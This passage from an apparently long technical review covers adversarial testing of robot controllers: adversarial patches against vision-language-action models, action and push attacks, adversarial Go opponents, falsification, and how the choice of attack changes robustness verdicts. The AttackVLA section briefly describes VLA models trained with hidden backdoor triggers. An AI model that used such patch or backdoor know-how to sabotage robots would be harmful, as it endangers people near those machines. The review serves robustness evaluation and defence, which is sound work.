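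Han and colleagues also report failure rates of 100% (white-box) and 79.3% (black-box) under the heading "physical". They optimised these patches on a model trained with recordings of real robots. But the rates with no patch and with an ordinary patch exactly match the simulated ones in every suite, so the test runs appear to come from LIBERO too.

In a demonstration on a real arm, a printed patch made the arm stop while it was moving a slice of bread to a basket. The arm resumed when the patch was removed and stopped again when the patch was put back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stop, but the study gives no failure rate over repeated trials and didn't repeat the sequence with an ordinary patch.

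Two other results lack the same control. In simulation, the robot's action matched the attacker's target in 25.0% of steps without a patch, 82.0% with the white-box patch and 67.3% with the black-box one. Han and colleagues conclude that the patch's optimisation, rather than its mere presence, caused the freezing, but a comparison with no patch can't separate the two. They also found that the attack still caused a 90% failure rate after heavy JPEG compression, compared with 23% without a patch. The 23% was apparently measured without compression, and compression that heavy may cause failures by itself.

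### Patches that transfer between policies

An attack doesn't need a target action. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that attacks only the visual encoder, the part of a VLA model that turns an image into lists of numbers for the rest of the network. The patch makes these numbers differ as much as possible from those of the clean image, and also changes how closely they match the words of the instruction. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, but not the rest of the model or any knowledge of the robot.

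Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, instead targeted the numbers just before the action output. They optimised the patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a policy that both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. They then used the same patch on four other policies without access to them. The patch is a 25 cm square that lies under an object the robot has to move. During optimisation, the software projected the square into the views of the fixed and wrist cameras, hiding the parts behind other objects.

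Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. No single object on the table could produce both patches, so their results for policies with two cameras are weaker evidence about a physical attack.

All three studies included an unoptimised patch, so their results can be compared. The table shows failure rates on LIBERO, averaged over the four suites.

| Study | Policy | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch |
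|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, black-box | π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues, encoder access | OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| | OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| | π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, white-box | FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, transferred | LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 63.3% |
| | Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 61.3% |
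| | OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| | π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 74.0% |

Han and colleagues used an ordinary picture as the unoptimised patch, Xu and colleagues used Gaussian noise, and Liu and colleagues used a random pattern. The patch's effect ranged from about 5 to 33 percentage points, so a tester can't correct for it with a figure from another study.

The averages obscure cases where random noise causes much of the damage. Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who has only the public base model, not the version fine-tuned for the task. This attacker's patch raised π0's failure rate from 14.7% to 23.9%, but random noise alone raised it to 19.4%, about half of the increase. The patches transferred much better between tasks. Those optimised on the Spatial suite did about as much damage to OpenVLA and π0 on the other three suites as patches made for those suites, and somewhat less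 to OpenVLA-OFT.

Liu and colleagues optimised two versions of their patch on the Long suite, each with a different distance measure. On the Spatial suite, FastWAM failed in 45% of runs with a random patch and in 42% and 51% with the optimised ones, so nearly all the harm came from having any patch under the object. On the Object suite, Cosmos Policy never failed with a random patch but failed in 93% of runs with the more effective optimised patch. This is much stronger evidence that the optimisation itself causes failures, and it comes from a policy and a suite that the attacker hadn't used.

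For some policies, a patch's position matters as much as its pattern. FastWAM failed in 38% of runs with a random patch under the object, but in only 14% to 27% with the optimised patches at three other places on the table. A control patch in an empty corner would therefore understate the harm any patch does under the object.

Liu and colleagues also claim that an attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the patch. They tested six tasks that each involved two objects and put the patch under the second one. Across five policies, only 7 of 300 runs succeeded with one version, and in 90% of the failed runs the robot had handled the first object correctly. This fits their claim, but the test had no random patch for comparison, and a robot that handles two objects in turn may often fail at the second one anyway.

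Testing with a noise patch can't replace testing with an optimised one either. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder to produce nearly the same numbers for patched images as for clean ones. The fine-tuned model failed 26.8% of the time without a patch and 27.2% with a noise patch, but 65.8% with a patch optimised by their own attack. It failed 78.3% of the time with a patch from UADA, an older attack that pushes the action far from the correct one. The defence had trained only on patches from Xu and colleagues' attack, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model look more robust than it was.

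### Several attacks under one protocol

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a range of existing attacks on three VLA models in LIBERO. The main results are hard to compare across attacks, despite the shared protocol, because the definition of success varies. Some attacks count as successful when the robot fails its task, and others only when the arm stays still for the whole run.

| Attack | What it changes | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
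|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Patch in view | Task fails | 100% | 39.5% | not tested |
| TMA | Patch in view | Task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
| FreezeVLA | Camera image | Arm stays still | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| PGD | Camera image | Arm stays still | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| RoboGCG | Written instruction | Arm stays still | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0% |

PGD's 17% on OpenVLA counts only the runs in which it froze the arm. The other 83% may include task failures, because a run in which the arm swung wildly and failed the task would count as a failed attack. Li and colleagues call PGD a weak baseline, but these figures show only that it rarely froze the arm. The success rate for TMA, which steers the robot towards a chosen action, can overstate how well the attack works, because any task failure counts as a success even if the robot never took that action.

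Li and colleagues warn that a failure under attack may come from the model's own limitations. They trained versions of each model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts only when a trigger appears. With no trigger present, the backdoored SpatialVLA models still failed in 39% to 43% of runs, about as often as the original SpatialVLA failed under UADA. On the longest tasks they failed in 77% to 86% of runs, compared with 82.8% for the original under UADA. The comparison isn't exact because these are different trained models, but ordinary failure could explain much of UADA's apparent success on SpatialVLA.

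The same doubt applies to the real robot. Li and colleagues printed a TMA patch and placed it in front of an arm controlled by π0-FAST, which then failed in 42.5% of runs. The failure rate in simulation was only 24.8%, although printing and changing light would normally weaken a patch. Their backdoored versions of π0-FAST failed 40% of real tasks even without a trigger, so the printed patch may have added very little. Alternating runs with the printed patch, an ordinary patch and no patch would show how much it added.

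### Older imitation-learning methods

VLA models, like the smaller robot controllers before them, learn largely by imitating recorded demonstrations. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, attacked five imitation-learning methods on simulated manipulation tasks. They used PGD and universal perturbations (one fixed pattern for all images). Both change pixel values only slightly and assume the attacker can alter the camera's data, so they are not patch attacks.

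Two of the methods needed new attacks because they don't compute an action in a single pass. Implicit behaviour cloning gives each candidate action a score called its energy and selects an action with low energy from random samples. A target action is unlikely to be among those samples, so an ordinary gradient attack can't optimise towards it. Patil and colleagues added the target to the samples, changed the image to lower the target's energy relative to the others, and repeated this with fresh samples. Diffusion policies start from a random action and remove noise from it in several steps. Attacking only the later steps was effective and took less computation than attacking all of them.

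Most of the methods were highly vulnerable, and perturbations transferred between algorithms, vision networks and tasks. Diffusion policies were the most robust. Patil and colleagues suggest that this is because they predict several actions at once, since shortening the predicted sequence made the policies much less robust.

Han and colleagues later made π0-FAST fail in every run, even though it also predicts sequences of actions. The pixels in their patch could change by any amount, so predicting ahead may still help against small perturbations, even if it offers little protection against a patch.

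### Natural changes to the image

Training against small pixel perturbations doesn't necessarily protect a controller from ordinary changes to the picture. Ezgi Korkmaz reported in 2023 that game-playing agents trained this way remained vulnerable to natural changes in brightness, contrast, blur and perspective. One likely reason is that such training covers only images within ε of the original, and the lamp in the earlier example moves every pixel far outside that range.

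Natural changes are easy to search because they have few parameters. Brightness and contrast need only two:

o′ = c (o − 0.5) + 0.5 + b

where c scales the contrast and b shifts the brightness. Nine values of each give 81 combinations, so 20 episodes per combination take 1,620 episodes and no gradients. Recording the same scene at different times of day gives a realistic range for both. A change of viewpoint is harder to imitate by editing the image, because nearby objects should shift more than distant ones, so the tester should move the simulated camera.

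Natural changes can do as much harm as an optimised object. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLA models, π0 and RDT, on 13 two-armed tasks with a textured sphere of 3 cm radius in the simulated workspace. The attack had no access to gradients. Instead, it changed all 49,152 colour values of the texture at once in random directions, ran the robot with the change and with its opposite, and moved the texture towards whichever did more harm. Each task had an easy version with a clean desk and a hard version with random lighting, materials and clutter.

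| Condition | π0, failed runs | RDT, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean desk | 24.9% | 42.9% |
| Clean desk with sphere | 63.6% | 74.3% |
| Random lighting, materials and clutter | 64.6% | 66.5% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.9% |

The natural changes and clutter reduced π0's successes as much as a texture that took about a week to optimise. The combination was far worse than either alone. The sphere removed about half of π0's successes on a clean desk, but about 95% in the varied scenes. A patch or object tested only in a tidy scene may therefore look much less dangerous than it is.

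The study did not test a plain sphere as a control, so some of these failures might have happened with any unfamiliar ball on the desk. Another test suggests that this share is modest. When Yang and colleagues optimised the texture only to make the arm's motion jerky, π0's success rate on the clean desk fell by 11.6 points instead of 39.9. If a plain sphere lowers success no more than this weaker texture, the stronger texture's pattern accounts for most of the 39.9-point drop.

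They repeated five of the tasks on a real two-armed robot with a 3D-printed sphere. Adding the sphere raised the failure rate from 39.8% to 71.6% for π0 and from 56.8% to 82.4% for RDT. Unlike the real-arm figure in *AttackVLA*, these results include a no-attack rate for the same models and tasks. Measuring the effect of the texture would still require a comparison with a plain printed sphere.

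## Attacks on actuators, dynamics, commands and other agents

A drone controller that outputs the same thrust whatever it observes is immune to false observations. In still air it would pass every test in the previous sections, but one gust would push the drone off course permanently. Tests for this kind of failure keep the observations correct and instead change the action on its way to the motors, the forces on the robot, its commands, its surroundings or the behaviour of other agents.

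Robustness to false readings can conflict with robustness to disturbances. The vehicle from the section on sensor spoofing steers towards x = 0 with velocity u = −kx. If a wind pushes it sideways at 0.2 m/s, it settles where the steering cancels the wind, 0.2/k metres from its target. Halving k from 1 to 0.5 reduced the effect of rapidly changing false readings, but it doubles this distance from 0.2 m to 0.4 m.

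### Perturbed actions

In an action attack, the controller chooses an action a from a correct observation, but the motors receive a different action. The additive form is a + δ, where no component of δ exceeds the budget ε in magnitude. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two more forms, each with a parameter α between 0 and 1. In the replacement form, the attacker's action ā replaces the controller's with probability α at each step. In the mixed form, the motors always receive (1 − α)a + αā. The paper relates replacement to sudden pushes and mixing to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot.

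Setting ε or α to 0.1 has a different effect in each form. If actions range from −1 to 1, the additive attacker can shift every action by 0.1. The mixing attacker can shift an action of 0 by 0.1 and an action of 1 by 0.2. The replacing attacker replaces one action in ten, but can change it from full thrust forwards to full thrust backwards.

For a finished controller that chooses a in state s, the worst-case values are

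additive: V(s) = min over δ of Q(s, a + δ)

replacement: V(s) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α · min over ā of Q(s, ā)

where Q is the return to expect after an action if the attack continues. Neither formula needs the controller's gradients, so gradient masking in the controller can't weaken the attack. The attacker does need a good estimate of Q.

The replacement form is a poor test of a broken motor because it rarely replaces many actions in a row. At 50 actions per second and α = 0.1, the attacker replaces about five actions per second, but the chance that it replaces any particular ten in a row is one in ten billion. A lasting fault therefore needs its own test. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) disables one front leg, one hind leg or both hind legs of a four-legged robot. Its training reward ignores body height and orientation when two legs fail, because the robot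 then has to drag itself along. Returns under such a reward aren't comparable between different faults.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, compared four additive attacks on simulated robots. The first two add uniform noise and random errors of full size. The third picks the δ with the lowest value according to an ordinary critic, which assumes that the attack then stops. The fourth uses a critic that assumes the attack continues. This attack-aware critic learns from the target

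R(s, a) + γ · min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ)

so it can plan for later perturbations without a separate adversary network. The defence trains the controller to do well according to both an ordinary critic and an attack-aware one.

| Robot | Training | No attack | Uniform noise | Full-size random errors | Ordinary critic | Attack-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Standard PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
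| | Action-robust | 3,135 | 2,588 | 1,961 | 890 | 523 |
| Walker | Standard PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| | Action-robust | 4,705 | 4,650 | 4,538 | 3,291 | 1,936 |
| Hopper | Standard PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
| | Action-robust | 3,413 | 3,379 | 3,244 | 2,967 | 2,575 |

The standard walker controller kept 92% of its return under full-size random errors but 31% under the attack-aware critic. Training with random action noise didn't fix this. Under the strongest attack, the noise-trained walker averaged 899 and the standard controller 1,319, a difference of only about one standard error.

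The action-robust controllers had the highest average in every column, but the strongest attack and the defence rely on the same kind of critic. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning to perturb the actions would be a more independent check.

The two studies had different results on whether robust training lowers performance without an attack. Tessler and colleagues found that training against their two attacks improved performance even without perturbations. When Nie and colleagues ran those methods on HalfCheetah, the better of the two scored 1,461 without an attack, compared with 9,745 for a controller with standard training. Differences in the training set-up may explain the discrepancy, which is a reason to report any robust controller's return without an attack next to its return under attack.

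### Steering a robot to the attacker's goal

An attacker can also learn to steer a robot to a chosen location by making small changes to its actions. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained such an attacker on two simulated robots that drive to a goal. The attacker had no access to the controller's weights. It received a reward whenever the robot moved closer to the attacker's goal and a penalty whenever the robot reached its original goal.

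One version of the attacker received only the controller's actions and the distance to the attacker's goal. On the simpler robot, with the two goals at least 0.5 units apart, it brought the robot to the attacker's goal 11.1 times per 1,000-step episode, while the robot reached its own goal 0.8 times. Another version also received the robot's sensor readings and did worse: the robot reached the attacker's goal 6.2 times and its own 2.7 times. An attacker can ignore extra information, so having it can't weaken the best possible attack, and the second version must have been harder to train. Only two of its five training runs reached high rewards, compared with four of five without the sensor readings. A tester with full access should therefore also try an attacker with fewer inputs.

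Controllers that often used full power were harder for the attacker to steer. If the motors cut off commands beyond their limits, this may be because pushing a full-power command further has no effect. Lee and colleagues point out that constantly switching between extremes wears out real parts, so frequent use of full power isn't an attractive defence.

Retraining a controller against the attacker cut the attacker's successes from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode. Without an attack, the retrained controller reached its own goal 9.4 times, down from 11.5 before retraining. The attacker stayed fixed during retraining, so a new one might have regained some of the attacker's lost successes.

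### Pushes and changed physical parameters

Standard push tests apply a simple force and increase it. *HAFO* (2025) pushes a simulated humanoid in eight horizontal directions, either constantly or for one second, and raises the force until the robot loses its balance. *ADAPT* (2026) pulls a humanoid's torso with a constant force while the robot tries to walk forwards at a set speed. The results, in newtons, are easy to compare between controllers. However, a force that doesn't react to the robot's steps may miss the moment when a small push would topple it.

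Other tests change mass, friction or delay and keep the new value for the whole episode. Some of these changes resemble action errors. If a drone is 10% heavier, the same thrust produces 1/1.1 ≈ 91% of the usual upward acceleration, as if the motors had lost 9% of their thrust. In this simple model at least, a controller that survives every additive attack of up to 9% of full thrust also survives the extra mass. A controller that survives the extra mass may still fail under those attacks, because an attacker can change the error at every step, while the added mass stays fixed.

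Delay between the controller and the motors destabilises a robot in the same way as delay in its sensors, and the effect depends on the sum of the two. Testing each delay separately could therefore miss a failure that they cause together.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) tested a four-legged robot under eight changed conditions, one of which delayed its joint commands by 0.05 seconds. The study compared a standard PPO controller with five controllers trained to do well in their worst episodes. Under the delay, the most cautious of the five, trained on its worst 5% of episodes, achieved nearly twice the average return of the standard controller. It also did best on rough ground and under pushes, but not in all eight conditions, so a ranking from one kind of disturbance may not hold for another.

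Engineers often train and test controllers with domain randomisation, which draws masses, frictions, forces and sensor errors at random. Random draws or a grid work well for a few constant parameters, since three parameters with ten values each give only 1,000 combinations. A push that changes over time is much harder to cover. If a tester draws a force between −100 and 100 newtons 50 times a second, the forces mostly cancel, and their average over one second is typically only about 8 newtons. Holding each force for longer reduces this cancellation, but the force still has to point the right way at the right moment in the robot's stride.

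Shi and colleagues tested their simpler walking controller with four kinds of random push: a constant push, a new random push every two seconds, a full-strength push in a random direction every two seconds, and a 0.2-second impact. These pushes did not react to the robot's movements, and they never toppled it. A trained attacker that did react to the robot's movements toppled it every time.

Shi and colleagues trained a controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood larger pushes than a controller without this training, but a trained attacker limited to 100 newtons still made it fall.

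### The four-legged robot study

Shi and colleagues mainly attacked the more robust ANYmal controller, which fell only when an attacker combined at least two of three channels: velocity commands, estimated orientation and pushes on the feet. They compare this to real failures of well-developed controllers, which often have several causes at once.

An operator could legitimately send the commands used in these attacks. They can be dangerous because they move the robot into a position where another disturbance does more harm. In simulation, an attacker with access to the shape of the ground first turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase, then made it fall there. On flat ground, the attacker did not turn the robot first.

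People rarely found such attacks by hand. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated robot run by the simpler controller, using a joystick to apply pushes and false commands. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. The fastest needed 4.0 seconds on average to make the robot fall, compared with 1.4 seconds for a learned attacker that could change its output only five times a second. Volunteers with more practice might have done better, but the result suggests that an engineer's failure to topple a robot by hand is weak evidence that its controller is robust.

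The study also turns the attack into a measurement. Instead of asking whether a controller survives a fixed force limit, the tester looks for the smallest limit at which it falls:

1. Train an attacker on a range of force limits and give it the current limit as an input, so that it can adapt to each one.
2. Start with a limit at which the robot falls.
3. Lower the limit until the robot withstands the attack.
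4. Record the smallest limit that still caused a fall, separately for each kind of terrain.

Shi and colleagues applied this to three controllers, training an attacker for each. The controller trained without random forces fell at the smallest limits, and the one trained with them withstood more. The third, which had also been retrained against a learned attacker, withstood the most, with a clear gain on uneven ground. The measure has a physical unit, and the tester doesn't have to pick a single budget in advance. It is still only an upper bound on the force needed to topple the robot, because a better attacker might need less.

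Retraining worked well on the ANYmal controller. During retraining, the robot faced the learned attacker with a probability of 5% and random disturbances the rest of the time. A larger share of attacks could have made it overcautious. Afterwards, a newly trained attacker failed to make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5° instead of 3°. The retrained controller also withstood the attacks on the real robot while an operator pushed it. Its average tracking error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any terrain, so retraining did little harm to normal walking.

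Retraining can also leave a weakness unfixed. In an experiment with the simpler controller, the first attacker could push the robot to only one side. After the controller was retrained against it, a new attacker that could push to either side toppled the robot by pushing it to the other side. Testing any retrained controller should therefore include training a new attacker with at least as much freedom as a real disturbance.

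Controllers that don't use neural networks can fail in the same way. Shi and colleagues used the same method to topple a simulated robot run by a model predictive controller, which chooses its actions by planning with a physical model.

### A humanoid robot

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The attacker can falsify the sensor readings and the map of the ground, and change the target joint positions, the strength of the motors' response and the torques. It also chooses at each step whether to attack, and incurs a fixed penalty each time it does. It mostly did not attack on flat ground, then attacked as the robot was about to climb stairs.

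They compared this attacker with randomly varying the same quantities within the same limits. The table shows the share of simulated runs that succeeded.

| Training of the controller | Tested with random variation | Tested with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random variation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A random test would have given the second controller nearly the same score as the third. The 95.7% should be read with some caution, because a new attacker trained against the third controller might find a different weakness, as in the ANYmal experiment with pushes from one side.

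Training against the attacker also helped on the real robot, with no attacker active. Each controller made 20 attempts on each of five terrains. The one trained against the attacker succeeded 90 times out of 100, and the one trained with random variation succeeded 64 times. The difference was largest on stairs, with 17 and 9 successes out of 20. This is good evidence that the attacker found weaknesses that matter in ordinary use.

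### Changed surroundings

An attacker can also rearrange the surroundings before the episode starts, for example by moving an obstacle, and then do nothing more. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested this in Overcooked, a video game in which one controller directs two cooks who make and serve soup. The attacker could add up to three items, such as an onion or a dish on a counter, but had nothing to move or remove because the counters started empty. The cooks could have produced every changed kitchen themselves during normal play.

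The attack uses the controller's gradients to estimate how much each possible item would reduce the probability of the controller's usual actions, then combines the items with the largest effects. The table gives average scores in one of the six kitchens.

| Controller | No change | Random items | Chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 400 | 36 | 5 |
| Trained against small observation errors | 288 | 48 | 51 |
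| Retrained on changed kitchens | 460 | 279 | 196 |

Random items caused most of the damage to the standard controller, so its main weakness was unfamiliar surroundings rather than carefully chosen arrangements. Training against small observation errors helped little, probably because an onion on a counter changes a few of the numbers that describe the kitchen by far more than the errors allowed in training. In the second row, the chosen items did no more damage than random ones, which suggests the search missed worse arrangements. The search scores each item separately and ignores their combined effect.

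For a robot, the equivalent test would move obstacles by up to a set distance and search for the worst layout. The result in a two-dimensional game doesn't show how large the effect would be on a robot. The test is simple to run, though, because the attacker only has to choose a few positions per episode.

### Opponents trained to exploit a controller

A person or another machine can disturb a controller just by behaving unusually near it. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents, called adversarial policies, to do this against fixed controllers in contests between simulated humanoid robots. The opponents often won with seemingly random, uncoordinated movements. Controllers did better against these opponents when they could no longer observe the opponent's position, so the movements worked mainly by changing what the controllers observed.

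Even capable programs have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The opponent exploited KataGo's mistakes in handling groups of stones that form a ring, and could win even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. A Go expert on the research team learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

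KataGo's developers then added positions with this attack to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original opponent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that they still lost to new opponents. One won 91% of its games against a version from December 2023 by repeatedly getting it to give away two stones, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more positions. Another used the ring attack again and won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024 that examined 65,536 positions per move. As with the ANYmal robot, retesting against only the old attacker gives little evidence of how well the system will handle a new one.

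*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden) tested two controllers that follow another car on a motorway, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. Each controller's target was a two-second gap to the car in front. An adversarial agent drove the front car and was trained with a reward that rose as the time gap shrank. It could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its speed had to stay within set limits.

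In ten hours of earlier tests with hand-written manoeuvres, neither controller had crashed. The imitation controller looked safer because its smallest gap was 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the other. The trained driver reversed this ranking, causing 11,227 collisions with the imitation controller and 16 with the other over 50,000 episodes against each. These counts include episodes in which the driver was still learning, so they aren't failure rates on the road, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

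The collisions also showed that the imitation controller failed because it accelerated to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking. The adversary learned to open a gap, wait until the controller was accelerating hard and then brake. It learned different ways to set this up in different training runs, so Kuutti and colleagues recommend combining several runs.

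### Searching for violations of a safety rule

Engineers used similar searches to test conventional control software long before learned controllers became common. In falsification, the tester writes a safety rule precisely, often in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. The tester then searches for a scenario that breaks the rule, for example by varying a pedestrian's starting position, the friction of the road or a sequence of pushes.

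To guide the search, each run receives a score that measures how close it came to breaking the rule. For the rule "the distance to the nearest obstacle is always above 2 m", the score is

ρ = min over t of [d(t) − 2]

where d(t) is the distance in metres at time t. If the distances in a run are 12, 7, 3.5, 2.4 and 5 m, the score is 0.4, so the robot kept the rule with 0.4 m to spare. If the smallest distance is 1.7 m, the score is −0.3 and the run violates the rule. The search tries to make the score negative, and random search, an evolutionary method or a trained adversary can all do this. A plain pass or fail would give the search no sign that 2.4 m is closer to a violation than 12 m.

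The score differs from a return because it depends only on the worst moment. Suppose a robot stays 2.1 m from a wall for a minute in one run, and in another stays 50 m away except for one moment at 1.5 m. The average distance makes the first run look more dangerous, but only the second breaks the rule. The worst moment can also fall between two recorded values. If the distance changes at up to 5 m/s and the simulator records it every 0.1 seconds, the true minimum can be 0.25 m below the lowest recorded value, so a score of 0.2 doesn't guarantee that the run obeyed the rule.

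Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure. According to Kuutti and colleagues, Koren and colleagues used it on a simulated autonomous vehicle by controlling the pedestrians and the noise in the vehicle's sensors. The search maximises

Σₜ log p(xₜ), subject to a failure occurring

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance x at time t. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, one that lies z standard deviations from the average lowers the sum by z²/2. A single jump of three standard deviations therefore costs 4.5, as much as nine small deviations of one standard deviation each. This penalises bizarre attacks without forbidding them, but the result is only as realistic as the assumed probabilities.

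### Scenarios that no controller could survive

An unconstrained adversarial search will soon find accidents that no controller could avoid. Kuutti and colleagues describe an earlier adversary that rammed the tested car from behind at high speed, which reveals little about the car's controller. They placed their own adversary in front of the tested car and limited its speed and acceleration, so that the tested car was responsible for keeping its distance.

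Simple physics can often decide whether a crash was avoidable. Suppose two cars drive at speed v, the front one brakes to a stop, and the rear one brakes just as hard after a reaction time τ. The rear car then needs a gap of at least

v × τ

At 30 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a car travels 15 m before it starts to brake. If a scenario starts with another car cutting in 10 m ahead and braking to a stop, any controller that can only brake will crash, so the tester should reject the scenario. If the gap at the start is 60 m, the crash counts against the controller. The tester has to check the gap at the start of the scenario rather than just before the crash, because a controller that drives too close to the car in front can itself make a crash unavoidable.

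Such a formula rarely exists for a walking robot. The tester can instead record the pushes and commands that made the robot fall and replay them on other controllers, including slower or more cautious ones. The replay has to use the recorded disturbances because a live attacker would adapt to each new controller. The scenario was survivable if any of these controllers stays upright, but it may have been survivable even if they all fall. In that case, training a new controller against the attack, as suggested earlier for large budgets, gives a stronger check.

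Kuutti and colleagues would blame the pedestrian for most of the collisions that Koren and colleagues found. But a careful driver might still have stopped in time, and testers who rejected every such case would miss failures to avoid pedestrians who make mistakes.

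## How the choice of attack changes the verdict

The choice of attack can change how much of its return a controller appears to keep, which of two controllers appears more robust, and whether a defence appears to work. An engineer can still choose the right controller if a test overstates every controller's robustness by about the same amount, but will deploy the wrong one if the test ranks them incorrectly.

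Sun and colleagues tested three kinds of defended controller in 2021. SA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalises a controller during training if a perturbation within the budget could change its action substantially. ATLA-PPO trains the controller and an SA-RL adversary alternately, and PA-ATLA-PPO does the same with a PA-AD adversary. The budgets match those in the earlier tests of undefended controllers, and each figure is an average return over 50 episodes.

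| Robot | Training | No attack | Random noise | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,449 | 3,325 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
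| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 4,178 | 4,129 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

### How robust a controller looks

On Ant, the ATLA-PPO controller kept 77% of its return under Robust Sarsa, 70% under SA-RL and 4% under PA-AD, all with the same budget.

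Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, found a similar gap in the Atari game BankHeist. They attacked a DQN controller trained with Radial, a defence that minimises a worst-case estimate of the controller's training loss. With ε = 3/255, this controller scored 1,178 without an attack, 1,176 under ten-step PGD and 508 under PA-AD. On an undefended controller, PGD was the stronger attack, cutting the score from 1,308 to 0, while PA-AD cut it to 102. A tester who compared the two attacks only on the undefended controller would have picked PGD, and then reported that the Radial controller lost almost nothing. Trying an attack on an undefended controller is a good check that the attack works, but it doesn't show which attack is strongest against a defended one.

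No attack is reliably the strongest on defended controllers either. Two later studies ran the same three learned attacks on other defences: *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026). The table shows how many times each attack gave the lowest return.

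| Study | Pairs of defence and robot | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 16 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | 24 | 13 | 8 | 3 |

The 2026 study trained three times as many PA-AD attackers as Robust Sarsa critics, so PA-AD had plenty of attempts. In 9 of the 24 cases, the two strongest attacks were within 2% of each other, so which one ranked first means little. But a tester who used only PA-AD, which looked sufficient in 2021, would have reported a return of 4,510 for one HalfCheetah controller whose return SA-RL reduced to 3,728.

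### Whether a defence appears to work

On Ant, SA-PPO has a return of 3,412 under Robust Sarsa, compared with 268 for the undefended controller in the earlier tests, which looks like a clear success. Under PA-AD, SA-PPO's return is −1,296 and the undefended controller's is −2,580, so the defence still helps, but not enough to make the robot usable under attack.

In other cases, the choice of attack determines whether the defence seems to help or harm. Li and colleagues trained 17 controllers with each method and reported the median performance. The table compares their undefended and Radial controllers for the two-legged walker.

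| Attack on the walker | Undefended | Radial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,662 | 2,531 |
| MaxDiff | 4,507 | 2,316 |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,062 | 1,239 |
| SA-RL | 719 | 426 |
| PA-AD | 336 | 1,353 |

Radial roughly halved the return under the MaxDiff attack but quadrupled it under PA-AD. The lowest return across the attacks was 336 without Radial and 426 with it, so Radial seems to have helped very little here, and it reduced the clean return by almost half.

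### Which controller ranks higher

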